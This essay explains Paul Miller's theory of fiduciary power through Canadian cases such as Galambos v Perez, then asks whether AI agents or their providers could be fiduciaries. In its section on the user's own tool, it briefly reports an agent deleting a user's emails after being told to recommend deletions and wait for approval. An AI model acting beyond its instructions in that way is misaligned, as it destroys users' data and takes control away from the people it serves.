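# Paul Miller's theory of fiduciary power and its application to AI agents

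## Fiduciary law and the question Miller set out to answer

A fiduciary holds power over the interests of another person, the beneficiary, and must use it for the beneficiary. Trustees are the oldest example. A trustee controls the money, and the trustee's decisions affect the people the trust supports. A lawyer negotiating a settlement is in much the same position toward the client, as is a director voting to sell part of a company. Each has discretion, which means room for judgment within the limits of an authority. Each also owes a duty of loyalty and may not use the power for personal gain or to benefit a third party.

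In *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability* (2011), Paul B. Miller, a legal philosopher at Notre Dame Law School, proposed an account of what these relationships have in common. Miller argues that a fiduciary relationship exists wherever one party has discretionary power over the significant practical interests of another, and that the duties follow from that structure. These interests are, roughly, the real matters of welfare, personality and rights that someone else's decision can affect. The theory is an obvious one to try on AI agents, software that now sends messages and spends money for its users. But Miller developed it for a different purpose, out of a long disagreement among Canadian judges, and it is hard to judge how widely the theory applies without knowing what they disagreed about.

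### Two questions, and trouble with the first

A court hearing a claim against an alleged fiduciary first asks whether the relationship was fiduciary and, if it was, then asks whether the fiduciary breached a fiduciary duty. Miller accepts this sequence, which is conventional across the common law world, but he is concerned that judges had no good way of answering the first question. They more or less agreed on a core of fiduciary relationships but had never settled why those relationships counted as fiduciary. In 1988 the Chief Justice of Australia joked that Canada's population consisted of people who owed fiduciary duties, people who were owed them, and judges inventing more.

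Whether someone is a fiduciary can greatly affect how much money they owe. As the law professor D. Gordon Smith explained in a 2013 review of Miller's work for Jotwell, the standard remedy against a disloyal fiduciary is disgorgement, which is based on what the fiduciary gained, not what the beneficiary lost. Someone who becomes a fiduciary without realising it therefore faces a much heavier liability than someone who has broken a contract.

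The older way to decide whether a relationship is fiduciary is by category, an approach lawyers call status-based. The judge classifies the relationship (trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, debtor and creditor) and checks whether courts already treat that class as fiduciary. The fiduciary classes grew out of the trust. English judges once asked whether a relationship resembled trusteeship closely enough, and called it a "quasi-trust" if it did. Company directors, partners and solicitors joined the list by analogy.

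This works well enough for familiar cases, but Miller objects that nobody said which similarities count. Some judges stressed trust and confidence, others vulnerability or inequality of power, and Commonwealth courts were divided over whether a doctor is a patient's fiduciary. The Supreme Court of Canada had also said more than once that a relationship in a recognised category may, in exceptional cases, not be fiduciary. Something other than category membership must therefore determine whether a relationship is fiduciary, and the status-based approach does not explain what.

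The second method, the fact-based one, looks for tell-tale features in the particular relationship. Its starting point in Canada is a dissent by Justice Wilson in *Frame v Smith* (1987), who picked out three:

- the fiduciary has scope to exercise some discretion or power;
- the fiduciary can use it unilaterally, in a way that affects the other party's legal or practical interests;
- the other party is peculiarly vulnerable to the fiduciary, or at the fiduciary's mercy.

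Wilson offered the list as a rough guide, and her colleagues disagreed for several years about what should be on it. In *Lac Minerals* (1989), a small mining company, Corona, disclosed confidential information about a promising property while negotiating a joint venture with a larger company, which then bought the property for itself. A majority of the judges found a breach of confidence, but the court split on whether the two companies were also in a fiduciary relationship. Justice La Forest thought they were. He added influence, trust, confidential disclosure and industry custom to the list, and treated vulnerability as optional. Justice Sopinka, for the majority on this point, thought they were not, and called dependency or vulnerability the one indispensable feature.

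Five years later, La Forest was in the majority in *Hodgkinson v Simms* (1994). An investor had put money into real estate developments on the advice of Simms, who was secretly taking referral fees from the developers. The majority held that Simms was a fiduciary. Sopinka and McLachlin dissented, saying that courts had imposed fiduciary duties only where reliance was total, a claim Miller considers doubtful. They also said that advice becomes fiduciary when one party cedes effective power to the other, which Miller found more useful.

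Miller has several objections to the lists. The same features appear in relationships that nobody regards as fiduciary. Sopinka himself conceded in *Lac Minerals* that a relationship might be fiduciary with some features missing, or not be fiduciary with all of them present. The key words were also ambiguous. "Vulnerable" could describe a patient with an addiction, whose weakness predates the relationship, or a rich and well-advised investor who is exposed only because someone else now has power over the investment. The investor's exposure is structural vulnerability, which the relationship itself creates. Judges switched between the two senses without saying so.

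Miller's deepest objection is that even a perfect list would not tell us what a fiduciary relationship is. This seems to be a philosopher's demand more than a lawyer's. A list that sorted every case correctly would give people most of the predictability they want from the law, even if no one could explain why it worked. But Miller was responding to Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who argued in 1993, from the economic analysis of law, that fiduciary relationships are not special and that fiduciary duties are contractual. A list of loosely connected features is a poor reply to that argument, and a definition might be a better one.

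Miller's definition is closer to Wilson's list than his criticism of lists suggests. Her first two features together come close to discretionary power over another's practical interests, and Miller acknowledges that the essential characteristics were among those judges had already identified. He drops the separate inquiry into whether a person is peculiarly vulnerable.

### *Galambos v Perez*

A case about a bookkeeper who lent money to her employer without being asked persuaded Miller that the courts were moving toward his view. According to the headnote in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2009), Estela Perez joined Michael Galambos's law firm in British Columbia as a part-time bookkeeper and in effect became its office manager, with unlimited signing authority on every account except the trust accounts. When the firm ran short of cash, she took out a personal loan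 and deposited $40,000 in its account. Galambos learned of this several days later and told her to repay herself with interest. She took back $15,000. As the firm's finances worsened, she put in more of her own money and charged some of its expenses to her credit card, until the advances came to about $200,000. Over the same period, the firm prepared wills for her and her husband and handled two mortgage transactions, all without charge.

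In 2004 Galambos went bankrupt and his law corporation went into receivership. Secured creditors took everything, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's case file, *Michael Z. Galambos, et al. v. Estela Perez*, and Perez recovered nothing. She sued for negligence, breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty. *Galambos v. Perez*, by the commercial law firm McCarthy Tétrault, adds that she hoped to recover money from his professional liability insurer.

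Her fiduciary claim used both of the older methods. She argued from status that Galambos was her lawyer and lawyers are fiduciaries, and from the facts that he had power over her and she depended on him. According to Miller, she accused Galambos of carelessness, not disloyalty. She said he should have supervised her better and kept her from acquiring a financial stake in the firm. McCarthy Tétrault's lawyers report that she also complained that he had not suggested she get independent legal advice, had kept telling her the firm's prospects would improve, and had put himself in a conflict of interest. Their account makes his conduct look somewhat worse than Miller's does, although the courts did not, in the end, hold him liable as a fiduciary for any of it.

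The trial judge dismissed the whole action in June 2006. He found that Perez was not vulnerable in her dealings with Galambos, that she probably knew more about his finances than he did, and that she had kept her power to decide whether to lend. In February 2008 the British Columbia Court of Appeal reversed his decision and awarded her $200,000. It agreed that the advances had nothing to do with the firm's legal work for her, but it found a "power-dependency" relationship in which she could reasonably expect Galambos to look after her interests. It held that he had taken advantage of her trust.

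The Supreme Court of Canada heard the appeal in April 2009 and restored the trial judgment that October, with Justice Cromwell writing for all nine judges. The status argument failed because the wills and mortgages were unconnected with the advances. In *Perez v. Galambos et al* (2009), Cromwell took care not to weaken the nearly absolute professional rule against lawyers borrowing from clients, but he found that the worry behind the rule did not arise because the firm had not taken advantage of its position as her lawyer to get the money.

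The fact-based argument failed for three reasons. The Court of Appeal had replaced the trial judge's findings with its own. It had relied on Perez's expectations alone, when a fiduciary must also have given some undertaking, express or implied, to act for the other person. And it had overlooked the need for discretionary power. The Supreme Court of Canada held that such power may not be enough by itself to create a fiduciary duty outside the recognised categories, but that "its absence ... negates the existence of such a duty." Galambos had no such power, because Perez made every decision about her money, whatever influence he had as an employer she admired. He could not make her lend or decide how much, and he often did not know she had done it.

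If anyone in that office had discretionary power over someone else's money, it was Perez, who could sign on the firm's accounts. She also kept her ordinary rights as a lender. The judges sent the question of an ordinary debt judgment against the law corporation back to the Court of Appeal, to decide if the parties could not agree.

In the Ontario Bar Association's *Case Summary Galambos v Perez, 2009 SCC 48*, Tim Dickson, who acted for Galambos, read the decision as setting two prerequisites, an undertaking and a transfer of discretionary power, for all fact-based fiduciary duties and "probably" for the recognised categories too. Miller thought the result plainly right and welcomed the insistence on power, but he wanted the court to go further. He regretted that Cromwell had kept the two old methods under new names, calling status-based relationships "per se" and fact-based ones "ad hoc".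 Miller's definition is therefore his own extension of the case, and the Canadian court did not adopt it as a complete test. *Galambos* is also an easy case on power, since the defendant had none. Cromwell acknowledged that what suffices to constitute power "may be controversial in some cases", but he did not need to decide where the line falls.

### What Miller wrote next

Miller has since developed the definition he gave in the 2011 article. In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* (2013), he described fiduciary power as a form of authority derived from the legal capacity of the beneficiary or of a benefactor, and justified the duty of loyalty as a way to secure the beneficiary's exclusive claim to that power. *Justifying Fiduciary Remedies*, a companion article from the same year, used the same claim to defend disgorgement. *The Fiduciary Relationship*, a book chapter circulated in 2013 and published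 in 2014, responds to sceptics who think the relationship cannot be defined or is not distinctive. *Dimensions of Fiduciary Loyalty* (2018) covers the content and function of the duties.

In *The Morality of Fiduciary Law* (2021), Miller asks which moral values fiduciary law serves, a question he had deliberately left alone before. He answers that it serves many, and that no single value, such as trust or autonomy, accounts for all of it. He had earlier claimed that the form of the fiduciary relationship is enough to justify the duties as a matter of law, which he describes as a modest claim by comparison.

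### Legal agents and AI agents

Agency is one of the recognised fiduciary categories, and its name is confusing in a discussion of AI agents. Agency law governs people who act for other people. Its leading American statement is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), and the legal scholar Noam Kolt quotes its definition in *Governing AI Agents* (2026). Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency is a fiduciary relationship in which one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to being represented by another person, the agent, who will work under the principal's control, and the agent consents to the role. An estate agent or a buyer for a shop can be a legal agent.

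A computer program cannot be a legal agent, at least for now. A comment to section 1.04 classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus, but notes that the drafters qualified it with the words "at present" and that a number of scholars reject it.

An AI agent is software that is built on an AI model and pursues a goal set by its user, choosing and taking actions along the way. Kolt compares a language model that produces text on request to a copilot, and an AI agent to an autopilot. OpenAI's first such product, Operator, appeared in January 2025. It could order groceries or book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

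Its current consumer agents, called Dots, do considerably more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported for *Fortune* that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, and can do so proactively. A Dot's access depends on which accounts and services the user connects. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, and opened them to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The company routes tasks to different models to save computing power, so the user may not know which model is handling a task. For Dots, OpenAI is both the developer, which trains the models, and the deployer, which offers the agent to the public. For other products these may be separate companies, and "provider" here means either.

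Miller's 2011 article is about fiduciary law in general and does not discuss AI, so any conclusion about Dots extends his theory beyond what he argued there. *Galambos* is still a useful starting point. Someone who connects an inbox and a payment card to a Dot looks more like Galambos, who let somebody else sign on his accounts, than like Perez, who made every lending decision herself. The comparison is limited because the signatory was a person whom a court could have held to fiduciary duties, whereas a Dot is a product, and the company that supplies it may never look at the particular email or purchase.

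## What counts as fiduciary power

In the 2011 article, Miller defined a relationship as fiduciary if one party "enjoys discretionary power over the significant practical interests of another". He wanted this to be the only test. A judge would ask whether the alleged fiduciary held this kind of power, instead of whether the relationship belonged to a recognised category or had enough of the usual features. Even a company director would not pass automatically, because Miller regards membership of the category as merely notional if the director has lost the powers of the office or has to follow someone else's directions.

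Miller acknowledges that others had similar ideas before him. Ernest Weinrib argued in *The Fiduciary Obligation* (1975) that the concept has two core elements: the fiduciary must have scope for discretion, and that discretion must be capable of affecting the other party's legal position. Justice Wilson's list in *Frame v Smith* begins with much the same two points, and Justice Cromwell cited Weinrib approvingly in *Galambos*. D. Gordon Smith, who has a rival theory, remarked in his Jotwell review that Miller's 2011 article draws heavily on earlier scholars. That seems right about the definition, but in the 2013 article Miller claims as his own a more exact account of what the power is and how the duties follow from it.

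Miller also changes a word in the 2013 article, so that the fiduciary now "exercises" power instead of enjoying it. A trustee who never acts still counts as a fiduciary, though the new word might suggest otherwise, because Miller says in the same article that possession of the power is what identifies the relationship.

### Access, influence or authority

The hardest word in the definition is "power", which could mean access, influence or authority. Access means being able to get at another person's affairs, as a cleaner with a house key can. Influence is the capacity to affect how those affairs turn out, and authority is a legal entitlement to act in relation to them. Miller finds some support for each reading, citing Robert Flannigan for access, Robert Muir for influence and Evan Fox-Decent for authority. Each reading is narrower than the one before, since influence usually depends on access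 and authority normally brings both. Miller chooses authority, so fewer people count as fiduciaries than under the other two readings.

AI agents can illustrate the difference between access, influence and authority. Someone who connects an inbox to one of OpenAI's Dots gives it access. If the Dot recommends a hotel, it may have influence. If it can book the hotel on the user's card without asking, the arrangement involves something closer to authority, though who holds that authority, if anyone, is a separate question.

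One of Miller's arguments that fiduciary power is a form of authority starts from how fiduciary relationships begin. Nobody becomes a trustee by accident, but a person can gain access or influence by luck. For example, a neighbour may overhear something about your debts and so acquire a hold over you. A person has authority only if someone confers it, they take it on, or the law prescribes it. Miller concludes that only authority fits the way the law says fiduciary relationships form.

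This is a good argument against counting accidental access, but it doesn't apply to access that someone grants on purpose. A householder deliberately gives the cleaner a key, and a business that hires a consultant invites influence. Miller could answer that the key is already a small grant of authority, because without it the cleaner would be trespassing. That is reasonable, but it makes access and authority hard to tell apart in the cases that matter. It also doesn't cover the consultant, who needs very little permission to express an opinion.

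Miller also argues from the courts' requirement that fiduciary power be discretionary. He thinks it makes little sense to speak of discretion in relation to access or influence, which a person either has or lacks. Authority, by contrast, comes with terms that can leave the holder a lot of room for judgment or almost none.

This seems the weakest of his arguments. There are plainly better and worse ways to use influence, even if one either has it or does not, which is itself doubtful. An adviser deciding which four of forty funds to mention is exercising judgment in any ordinary sense. Miller would answer that the adviser is just using an ability at will, whereas discretion is a feature of legal capacities. If "discretion" means legally conferred room for judgment, he is right that only authority can involve it, but only because his definition already includes authority.

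Miller's remaining argument is about structural vulnerability, the exposure that the relationship itself creates and to which, on his theory, fiduciary duties respond. If a person can gain power by luck, the exposure may have existed before any relationship did. Access to someone's affairs and influence over them also don't explain why one person should be specially responsible, since several people may have both at once. Authority does explain this, because it puts one identifiable person in a new position over another.

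Miller's best point is the one about singling someone out. But it assumes that duties rest on structural vulnerability alone, which Cromwell did not fully accept in *Galambos*, where he called vulnerability from outside the relationship relevant but less important. Hiring an adviser also creates a new exposure and singles out the adviser. The three arguments therefore strongly support the claim that power acquired by chance is not fiduciary, but give weaker support to the claim that fiduciary power requires legal authority.

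Authority that has no practical effect may not be enough either. In a footnote, Miller reasons that the beneficiary is not really dependent on someone with such authority, so it is "arguably not fiduciary". He hesitates to treat this as decisive, because an authority's effectiveness can vary with circumstances. But the footnote shows that influence still matters to him, and that he denies only that it is sufficient.

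### Whose interests, and what the fiduciary may do with them

Authority in general makes conduct rightful that would otherwise be wrongful. A surgeon may operate because the patient has consented, and directors may run a company because a statute says they may. Many people have authority in this sense without being fiduciaries, so Miller identifies three features of fiduciary authority. It leaves the holder room for judgment. It applies to a particular person or group, unlike a government's authority over everyone in its territory. And its content is limited by the terms on which the fiduciary received it or by the general law. A patient consents to a particular operation, not to whatever the surgeon thinks best. Even parents, whose authority is very broad, must stay within legal limits.

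The requirement of discretion excludes some people who have authority. A broker told to buy a hundred shares in a named company at the opening price has authority but hardly any room for judgment. Miller quotes Weinrib, who had already argued that the fiduciary obligation has nothing to "bite" on if someone has been told exactly what to do.

The interests must be practical, meaning that they are real and ascertainable matters of personality, welfare or right that Miller says are open to another person's authority. Matters of personality concern the choice of a person's aims when that person cannot settle them alone. Miller's examples are children and corporations, and a board exercises this kind of authority when it decides which purposes a charity will pursue. A doctor choosing treatment for a patient has authority over welfare. An agent who signs contracts for someone else, or a trustee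 who sells shares, has authority over rights. Australian courts have confined fiduciary liability to economic interests. Miller calls this arbitrary because nothing about the power makes money more exposed to it than health.

It is unclear how much the requirement of a practical interest adds to the definition. An interest counts as practical partly because someone else can have authority over it, so showing that a person has authority may leave little more to establish. Miller came close to saying this in 2013, when he wrote that the three kinds of interest are united by being matters that the person granting the authority would ordinarily have the exclusive legal capacity to decide.

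A bigger gap is that Miller never says how much must be at stake for a practical interest to be "significant". He comes closest when he remarks that the beneficiary must be "materially susceptible" to the authority, and he drops the word "significant" when he restates the definition at the end of his analysis. *Galambos* does not settle the question, because Cromwell wrote of "vital" practical interests in one paragraph and simply of practical interests in another. It is therefore unclear whether someone with complete discretion over another person's weekly groceries holds fiduciary power.

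A fiduciary may use the power to pursue the beneficiary's ends or to set them. A board pursues a company's ends when it approves a plan for reaching the company's existing objectives, while parents set a child's ends when they decide on the child's schooling. Most grants of authority allow a fiduciary only to pursue ends, and the beneficiary can specify which ones, as when a patient limits treatment to palliative care. Miller prefers these terms to the usual ones because saying that fiduciaries "act on behalf of" beneficiaries suggests that they are all representatives, and saying that they "advance" beneficiaries' interests suggests that the law requires them to achieve a result.

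### Where the authority comes from

The 2011 article is rather vague about the source of fiduciary authority, which Miller took up again in 2013. The law treats people as having legal capacities, such as the capacity to make contracts, own and sell property, or set up a trust, and people use these to get things done through law. According to the 2013 article, a fiduciary exercises a capacity that belongs to someone else. An agent who signs a lease binds the principal because the agent is using the principal's capacity to contract. Miller describes this as a limited substitution of one legal person for another. Within the mandate, the fiduciary decides whether, when and how to act, and the other person is bound by the decision, so the fiduciary does more than carry a message.

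The capacity may have belonged to someone other than the beneficiary. When a grandmother leaves money on trust for a grandchild, the capacity to dispose of the money was hers and had never been the grandchild's. Miller therefore allows the authority to come from a benefactor, either a private person or the state. Whatever the source of the authority, he regards the power as a means that belongs to the beneficiary, and he uses this premise to justify the duty of loyalty.

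The idea of derivation is most useful for explaining why some powerful parties are not fiduciaries. A bank that can raise the rate on a variable loan has discretion over something that matters greatly to the borrower. Its power comes from an agreement, concerns a particular person, and has limits, so the bank comes close to satisfying the 2011 account of authority. The 2013 version excludes the bank more easily, because the bank is exercising its own contractual right, not a legal capacity of the borrower's. Much the same is true of an employer who sets shifts.

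Parents and doctors fit the theory less well. It is a little strained to say that parents exercise a capacity that the state has given up for the child's benefit. Miller includes determining a person's medical treatment among the capacities a fiduciary can exercise, which fits a doctor treating an unconscious patient. But a patient who hears the options and picks one has already exercised that capacity. The surgeon then contributes skill and considerable judgment, and it is not obvious that any of the patient's legal capacity has passed to the surgeon.

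Miller's chapter *The Fiduciary Relationship*, in *Philosophical Foundations of Fiduciary Law* (2014), edited by Gold and Miller, calls the account the "fiduciary powers theory". It gives more prominence to the source of the powers, describing fiduciary relationships as typified by the exercise of powers that come from the legal personality of the beneficiary or a benefactor. Miller argues that the theory can explain the recognised fiduciary relationships and help settle disputes about others.

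### Rival accounts of the relationship

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel think the search is a mistake. On their account, people hire experts to achieve some goal, such as winning a lawsuit or earning a good return, but can't specify the steps or check how hard the expert is working, so a detailed contract would be useless. Courts therefore supply duties of loyalty and care, which are the terms the parties would have chosen if bargaining were cheap and promises always enforced. On this view, the duties arise from the cost of writing and policing a contract, and authority has no special importance.

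Miller gives many replies. Parents are fiduciaries without having contracted with their children. A lawyer owes the same loyalty to a client who is a judge, so a gap in expertise cannot be essential to a fiduciary relationship. Courts ask whether a relationship is fiduciary before they ask about its terms. And a hypothetical bargain does not bind people as a real one does. The example of parents seems the most damaging. Miller's claim that the core of loyalty is fixed, whatever the parties agreed, is less damaging because he accepts that consent can partly exclude fiduciary duties.

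An economic theory can accept that fiduciary relationships have something in common. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) argues that they all have an agency problem at their core, and that their common legal structure comes from it. An agency problem arises when one person acts for another but has interests of their own, and the other cannot fully monitor what they do. This theory is harder for Miller to dismiss because it offers its own answer to what fiduciary relationships have in common, a question he thinks the contract theorists refused to ask.

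Gordon Smith's "critical resource" theory is the closest to Miller's. For Smith, a fiduciary acts on behalf of another person and exercises discretion over a critical resource belonging to that person, and fiduciary law exists to deter opportunism. The resource does not have to be legal property, but its owner must have some practical control over it. Miller objects that Smith does not say what makes a resource critical, and that some fiduciaries are responsible for what nobody would call a resource, such as a child. The example of the child is persuasive. The objection about vagueness is less persuasive because Miller does not explain his own term "significant".

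Flannigan's account is broader. He traces fiduciary responsibility to the trust one person places in another. His concern is that the trusted person will divert value to themselves, which does not require legal authority. Miller replies that nobody agrees on what trust is, that it is present in many ordinary contracts, and that some fiduciary relationships begin without it. He also notes in the 2011 article that writers who rely on access tend to require it to be "special" or "extraordinary", without saying how to recognise that. These objections have force, but an account built around diverted value has an obvious advantage in cases where the fiduciary took a secret profit and never made a decision for anyone.

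Rotman (2017) makes a different sort of criticism in *Understanding Fiduciary Duties and Relationship Fiduciarity*. He thinks we must ask what the fiduciary concept is for as well as what it is, because otherwise we cannot say which dealings are fiduciary. He was responding to Remus Valsan, but he says that earlier writers also left this question unaddressed, and the same complaint could be made against Miller's articles of 2011 and 2013. Miller says that fiduciary power is held to serve the beneficiary's ends, but that is the purpose of the power, and Rotman is asking about the purpose of the law that governs it. Knowing the law's purpose would be most useful in borderline cases, where a definition can be applied in more than one way.

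### Advisers who do not decide

Advisers are the hardest borderline case. In *Hodgkinson v Simms*, the case of the secret referral fees, the client, Hodgkinson, was an investment professional, though tax planning was outside his expertise. Simms recommended the developments, but Hodgkinson made the investments himself and lost his money when the market crashed. If fiduciary power means authority, Simms does not seem to have had any, yet the majority held that he was a fiduciary.

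Justice La Forest, for the majority, treated advice as a critical feature of some fiduciary relationships. He approved a statement that a person can take on fiduciary obligations by giving advice "in a particular manner". Miller complains, with some justification, that nobody explained what that manner was. But in discussing the case, Miller does not say whether Simms meets his own definition of a fiduciary.

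Miller cannot easily say that advisers are wrongly classed as fiduciaries, because he relies on that classification himself. In 2011 he objected to defining fiduciaries as people who act on another's behalf, arguing that some recognised fiduciary relationships are advisory. His 2013 article opens with a list of professional fiduciaries that includes investment advisers. A defender of the theory therefore has to look elsewhere in Miller's work for a reply to the problem of advisers.

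Perhaps a client who always follows the advice has in effect handed over the decision. The dissenting judges in *Hodgkinson* said something like this when they asked whether one party had ceded "effective power" to the other, and Miller quotes the phrase to support his definition. But effective power without legal authority is just very strong influence, and he rejects influence as the test.

The adviser might instead have authority over the advice. Weinrib wrote of a "discretion to advise", and Miller quotes the passage without objection. An adviser does choose what to investigate and what to leave out. But authority, as Miller explains it, makes rightful what would otherwise be wrongful, and it is not generally wrongful to tell someone to buy a flat. Deriving the power from legal capacity does not help either, because the capacity at stake is the capacity to buy, which Hodgkinson exercised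 himself.

The most defensible reply is to distinguish advisers who trade for their clients from those who only recommend. Many investment advisers have a standing mandate to trade, which gives them fiduciary power on any version of the theory. Advisers who only recommend have none, so on this view *Hodgkinson* was wrongly reasoned. The reply is consistent, but it would contradict a leading decision of the court whose work Miller was building on, and he holds that a definition of a legal concept should cohere with the way judges understand and use it. A client like Hodgkinson could perhaps still sue in contract or negligence, but might have no way to make the adviser give up the secret fees.

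The objection shows that the definition does not cover everything courts have called fiduciary, but authority is still a good account of trustees, directors and agents. Sitkoff's agency problem and Flannigan's diverted value both explain what was wrong with Simms's conduct more easily than authority does. Smith's theory may not do much better than Miller's, because Smith takes discretion to mean a power to use or work with the resource, and Simms apparently had no such power over the money.

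For AI products, the narrow reading would distinguish recommending from acting. A chatbot that only recommends an investment would fall outside the definition, even if its provider took a commission from the seller. An AI agent that can place the order itself would not be excluded on that ground.

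## Whether using an AI agent creates a fiduciary relationship, and with whom

An AI agent that can buy things on a user's card may be doing the kind of thing fiduciaries do. But a fiduciary relationship can exist only if somebody has taken on power over the user's affairs, and it is not obvious who that is when software chooses what to buy.

### How someone becomes a fiduciary

In *Guerin* (1984), Justice Dickson of the Supreme Court of Canada said that a fiduciary relationship could arise by statute, by agreement, or perhaps by unilateral undertaking. In *Galambos*, Justice Cromwell rejected Perez's argument based on her expectations, but he also declined to accept Galambos's position that both parties must agree. The fiduciary must give an undertaking, but the other person does not always have to consent.

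Miller agrees that expectations alone do not create a fiduciary relationship. He thinks private law rests on an idea of equal freedom, under which nobody may compel another person to serve their ends. Even well-founded trust does not give one person a right to another's loyalty. So a user's belief that one of OpenAI's Dots is on their side, even if well-founded, does not by itself make OpenAI a fiduciary.

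Miller disagrees with Cromwell about what a fiduciary must undertake. Cromwell wrote of an undertaking to act loyally, and cited the legal scholar Lionel Smith for the view that a fiduciary must relinquish self-interest. Miller doubts that anyone has to renounce self-interest to become a fiduciary, or even know what duties come with the role. He tentatively suggests that a person must freely take on the power when they knew or ought to have known that it rightfully belongs to someone else.

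He also allows that the law may occasionally impose fiduciary status on someone who undertook nothing. His example is an unwitting or unwilling birth parent. The parent already has power over the child, and the law declares that power fiduciary. Miller thinks a legislature or court could do this in other cases, but only exceptionally.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011) dates from the same year as Miller's article and is stricter. About 12,500 residents of long-term care homes alleged that the province had inflated their charges for housing and meals to subsidise medical costs that it should have paid itself. The court struck out their fiduciary claim before trial. Chief Justice McLachlin held that outside the recognised categories, a claimant must show vulnerability arising from the relationship, and also:

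- an undertaking by the alleged fiduciary to act in the claimant's best interests;
- a defined person or class of people who are vulnerable to the fiduciary's control;
- a legal interest, or a substantial practical interest, that the fiduciary's discretion or control could harm.

McLachlin also required the alleged fiduciary to have given up everyone else's interests in favour of the claimant's, at least for the particular legal interest at stake. She called this a "forsaking". The province had not forsaken anyone's interests, because governments constantly have to balance the interests of different groups.

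Under this requirement, an AI company could escape the duty of loyalty by openly reserving the right to favour its commercial partners, because it would not have forsaken those partners' interests. Miller's version avoids this problem because it requires only that the company knew whose power it was using. But the parties may disagree about whose power that was. The company could argue that it was running a service under a contract and exercising only its own rights.

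### Three versions of a trip

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to arrange a three-night trip for at most $1,500 and saves a card with the provider. Whether this arrangement satisfies Miller's definition depends on how much the user lets the agent decide.

If the agent only returns a list of flights and hotels, the user makes every contract personally. The order of the list may strongly influence the user's choice, especially if the user always picks the top result, but influence is not authority, so on Miller's theory there is no fiduciary relationship. Advisers like Simms pose the same problem for the theory.

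If the user specifies the flight, hotel, room and price, and the agent just books and pays for them, the arrangement still involves authority, because charging the card without it would be wrongful. But Miller requires the power to be "substantially discretionary", so this agent falls outside his definition, as the broker with a fixed order did.

If the agent chooses the trip and pays for it, the arrangement fits the definition much better. The authority concerns one person's affairs and is limited by the dates and the $1,500 cap, but it leaves plenty of room for judgment within those limits. Contracts and money are what Miller calls matters of right. It is unclear whether $1,500 is "significant", since he sets no threshold. The wording of *Elder Advocates* may help the user more on this point, because "substantial" there applies to practical interests and not legal ones, and McLachlin gave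 property as the most obvious example of an interest that qualifies.

The distinction between an agent that books what the user specifies and one that chooses for the user is not very firm. Kolt lists discretionary authority among the problems that AI agents raise, and gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platforms are acceptable, whether there are unstated limits, when the agent should ask for consent, and whether it may delegate work to other agents.

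Instructions for a trip have smaller gaps of the same kind. The named room may have sold out, or the cheapest fare may be non-refundable. The agent may also have to accept a website's terms and conditions. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) expect some agents to do this without pausing for approval.

Perhaps every instruction leaves some discretion, but Miller requires substantial discretion, so not everyone who gives an instruction has a fiduciary. Choosing between two websites that sell the same room at the same price would hardly qualify. A more useful test might be what the agent may do when its instructions don't cover a situation. It has quite a lot of discretion if it may substitute a different hotel, but little if it stops and asks.

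Many arrangements fall in between, with the agent choosing a purchase and the user approving it. Miller remarks in a footnote that the beneficiary's knowledge or consent is irrelevant unless it erodes the discretion. A user who compares several options before approving one has kept the decision, while one who sees only a total and a button has given up most of it but can still refuse. It is hard to say whether this second user's approval erodes the discretion, and since the provider often designs the approval step, it may be able to affect the answer.

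### The user's own tool

If there is fiduciary power in the version where the agent chooses and pays, someone must hold it. Possibly only the user does. People who track their spending in a spreadsheet have not given anyone power over their money. If an AI agent is likewise only its user's instrument, as the Restatement's comment on computer programs implies, then a user who books a trip through an agent is booking it themselves.

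This seems right for an agent that the user runs alone. OpenClaw is an open-source agent released in November 2025. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta reported the following February that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox, even though she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

The software could affect her interests, and it went beyond her instructions. But where a user runs both the agent and its model on their own computer, no one else has authority over the inbox. The programmers who published the code did not take on power over anyone's email. They might be answerable for a badly designed product, but that would be a different claim.

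The answer is less clear if the agent sends each task to a company's hosted model. A company that only returns text to the user's own program looks more like an adviser than a trustee, so Miller's definition would probably exclude it. The definition is more likely to cover a company that also stores the user's card and makes the purchases, because that company does much more than supply a tool.

### The AI itself

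Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, proposes assigning fiduciary responsibilities to AI entities capable of human-like decision-making. Li has in mind AI members of company boards, robotic advisers and AI healthcare providers, and is partly responding to the difficulty of finding truly independent directors. The proposal has some appeal because it places responsibility on the entity that makes the decision.

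An AI agent does not itself fit Miller's theory of a fiduciary, at least under present law. Authority in his sense is a legal capacity that makes conduct rightful when it would otherwise wrong someone. Software has no legal duties, so it cannot commit such a wrong. If an AI agent charges a card without permission, any legal wrong is committed by a person or a company. Miller's later account, in which one legal person stands in for another, also excludes software because software is not a legal person. Software also cannot give an undertaking that binds it.

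There are also practical objections. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets to pay a judgment, so a duty that fell on the software alone would be unenforceable. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, adds that AI agents cannot form agreements or forfeit a licence.

The software lacks the necessary legal status, and it is less clear that it also needs a mind. A corporation has no mind of its own, yet trust companies act as trustees. A legislature could presumably give an AI system legal personality and some money, and Li's proposal would then be easier to reconcile with Miller's definition. *Agents Aren't Agents* accepts that AI agents may eventually gain legal personhood but argues that they would still be unsuitable, because several companies would continue to control what they do.

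### The provider

A company can hold authority, give undertakings and be sued, so the provider is the most plausible fiduciary for a hosted agent like a Dot. The provider could be a fiduciary even though nobody there chose the hotel. It would be odd if an investment firm with a mandate to trade stopped being its clients' fiduciary once it replaced its traders with a program, since the firm would still be using its discretion when it chose the program and decided how to adjust it.

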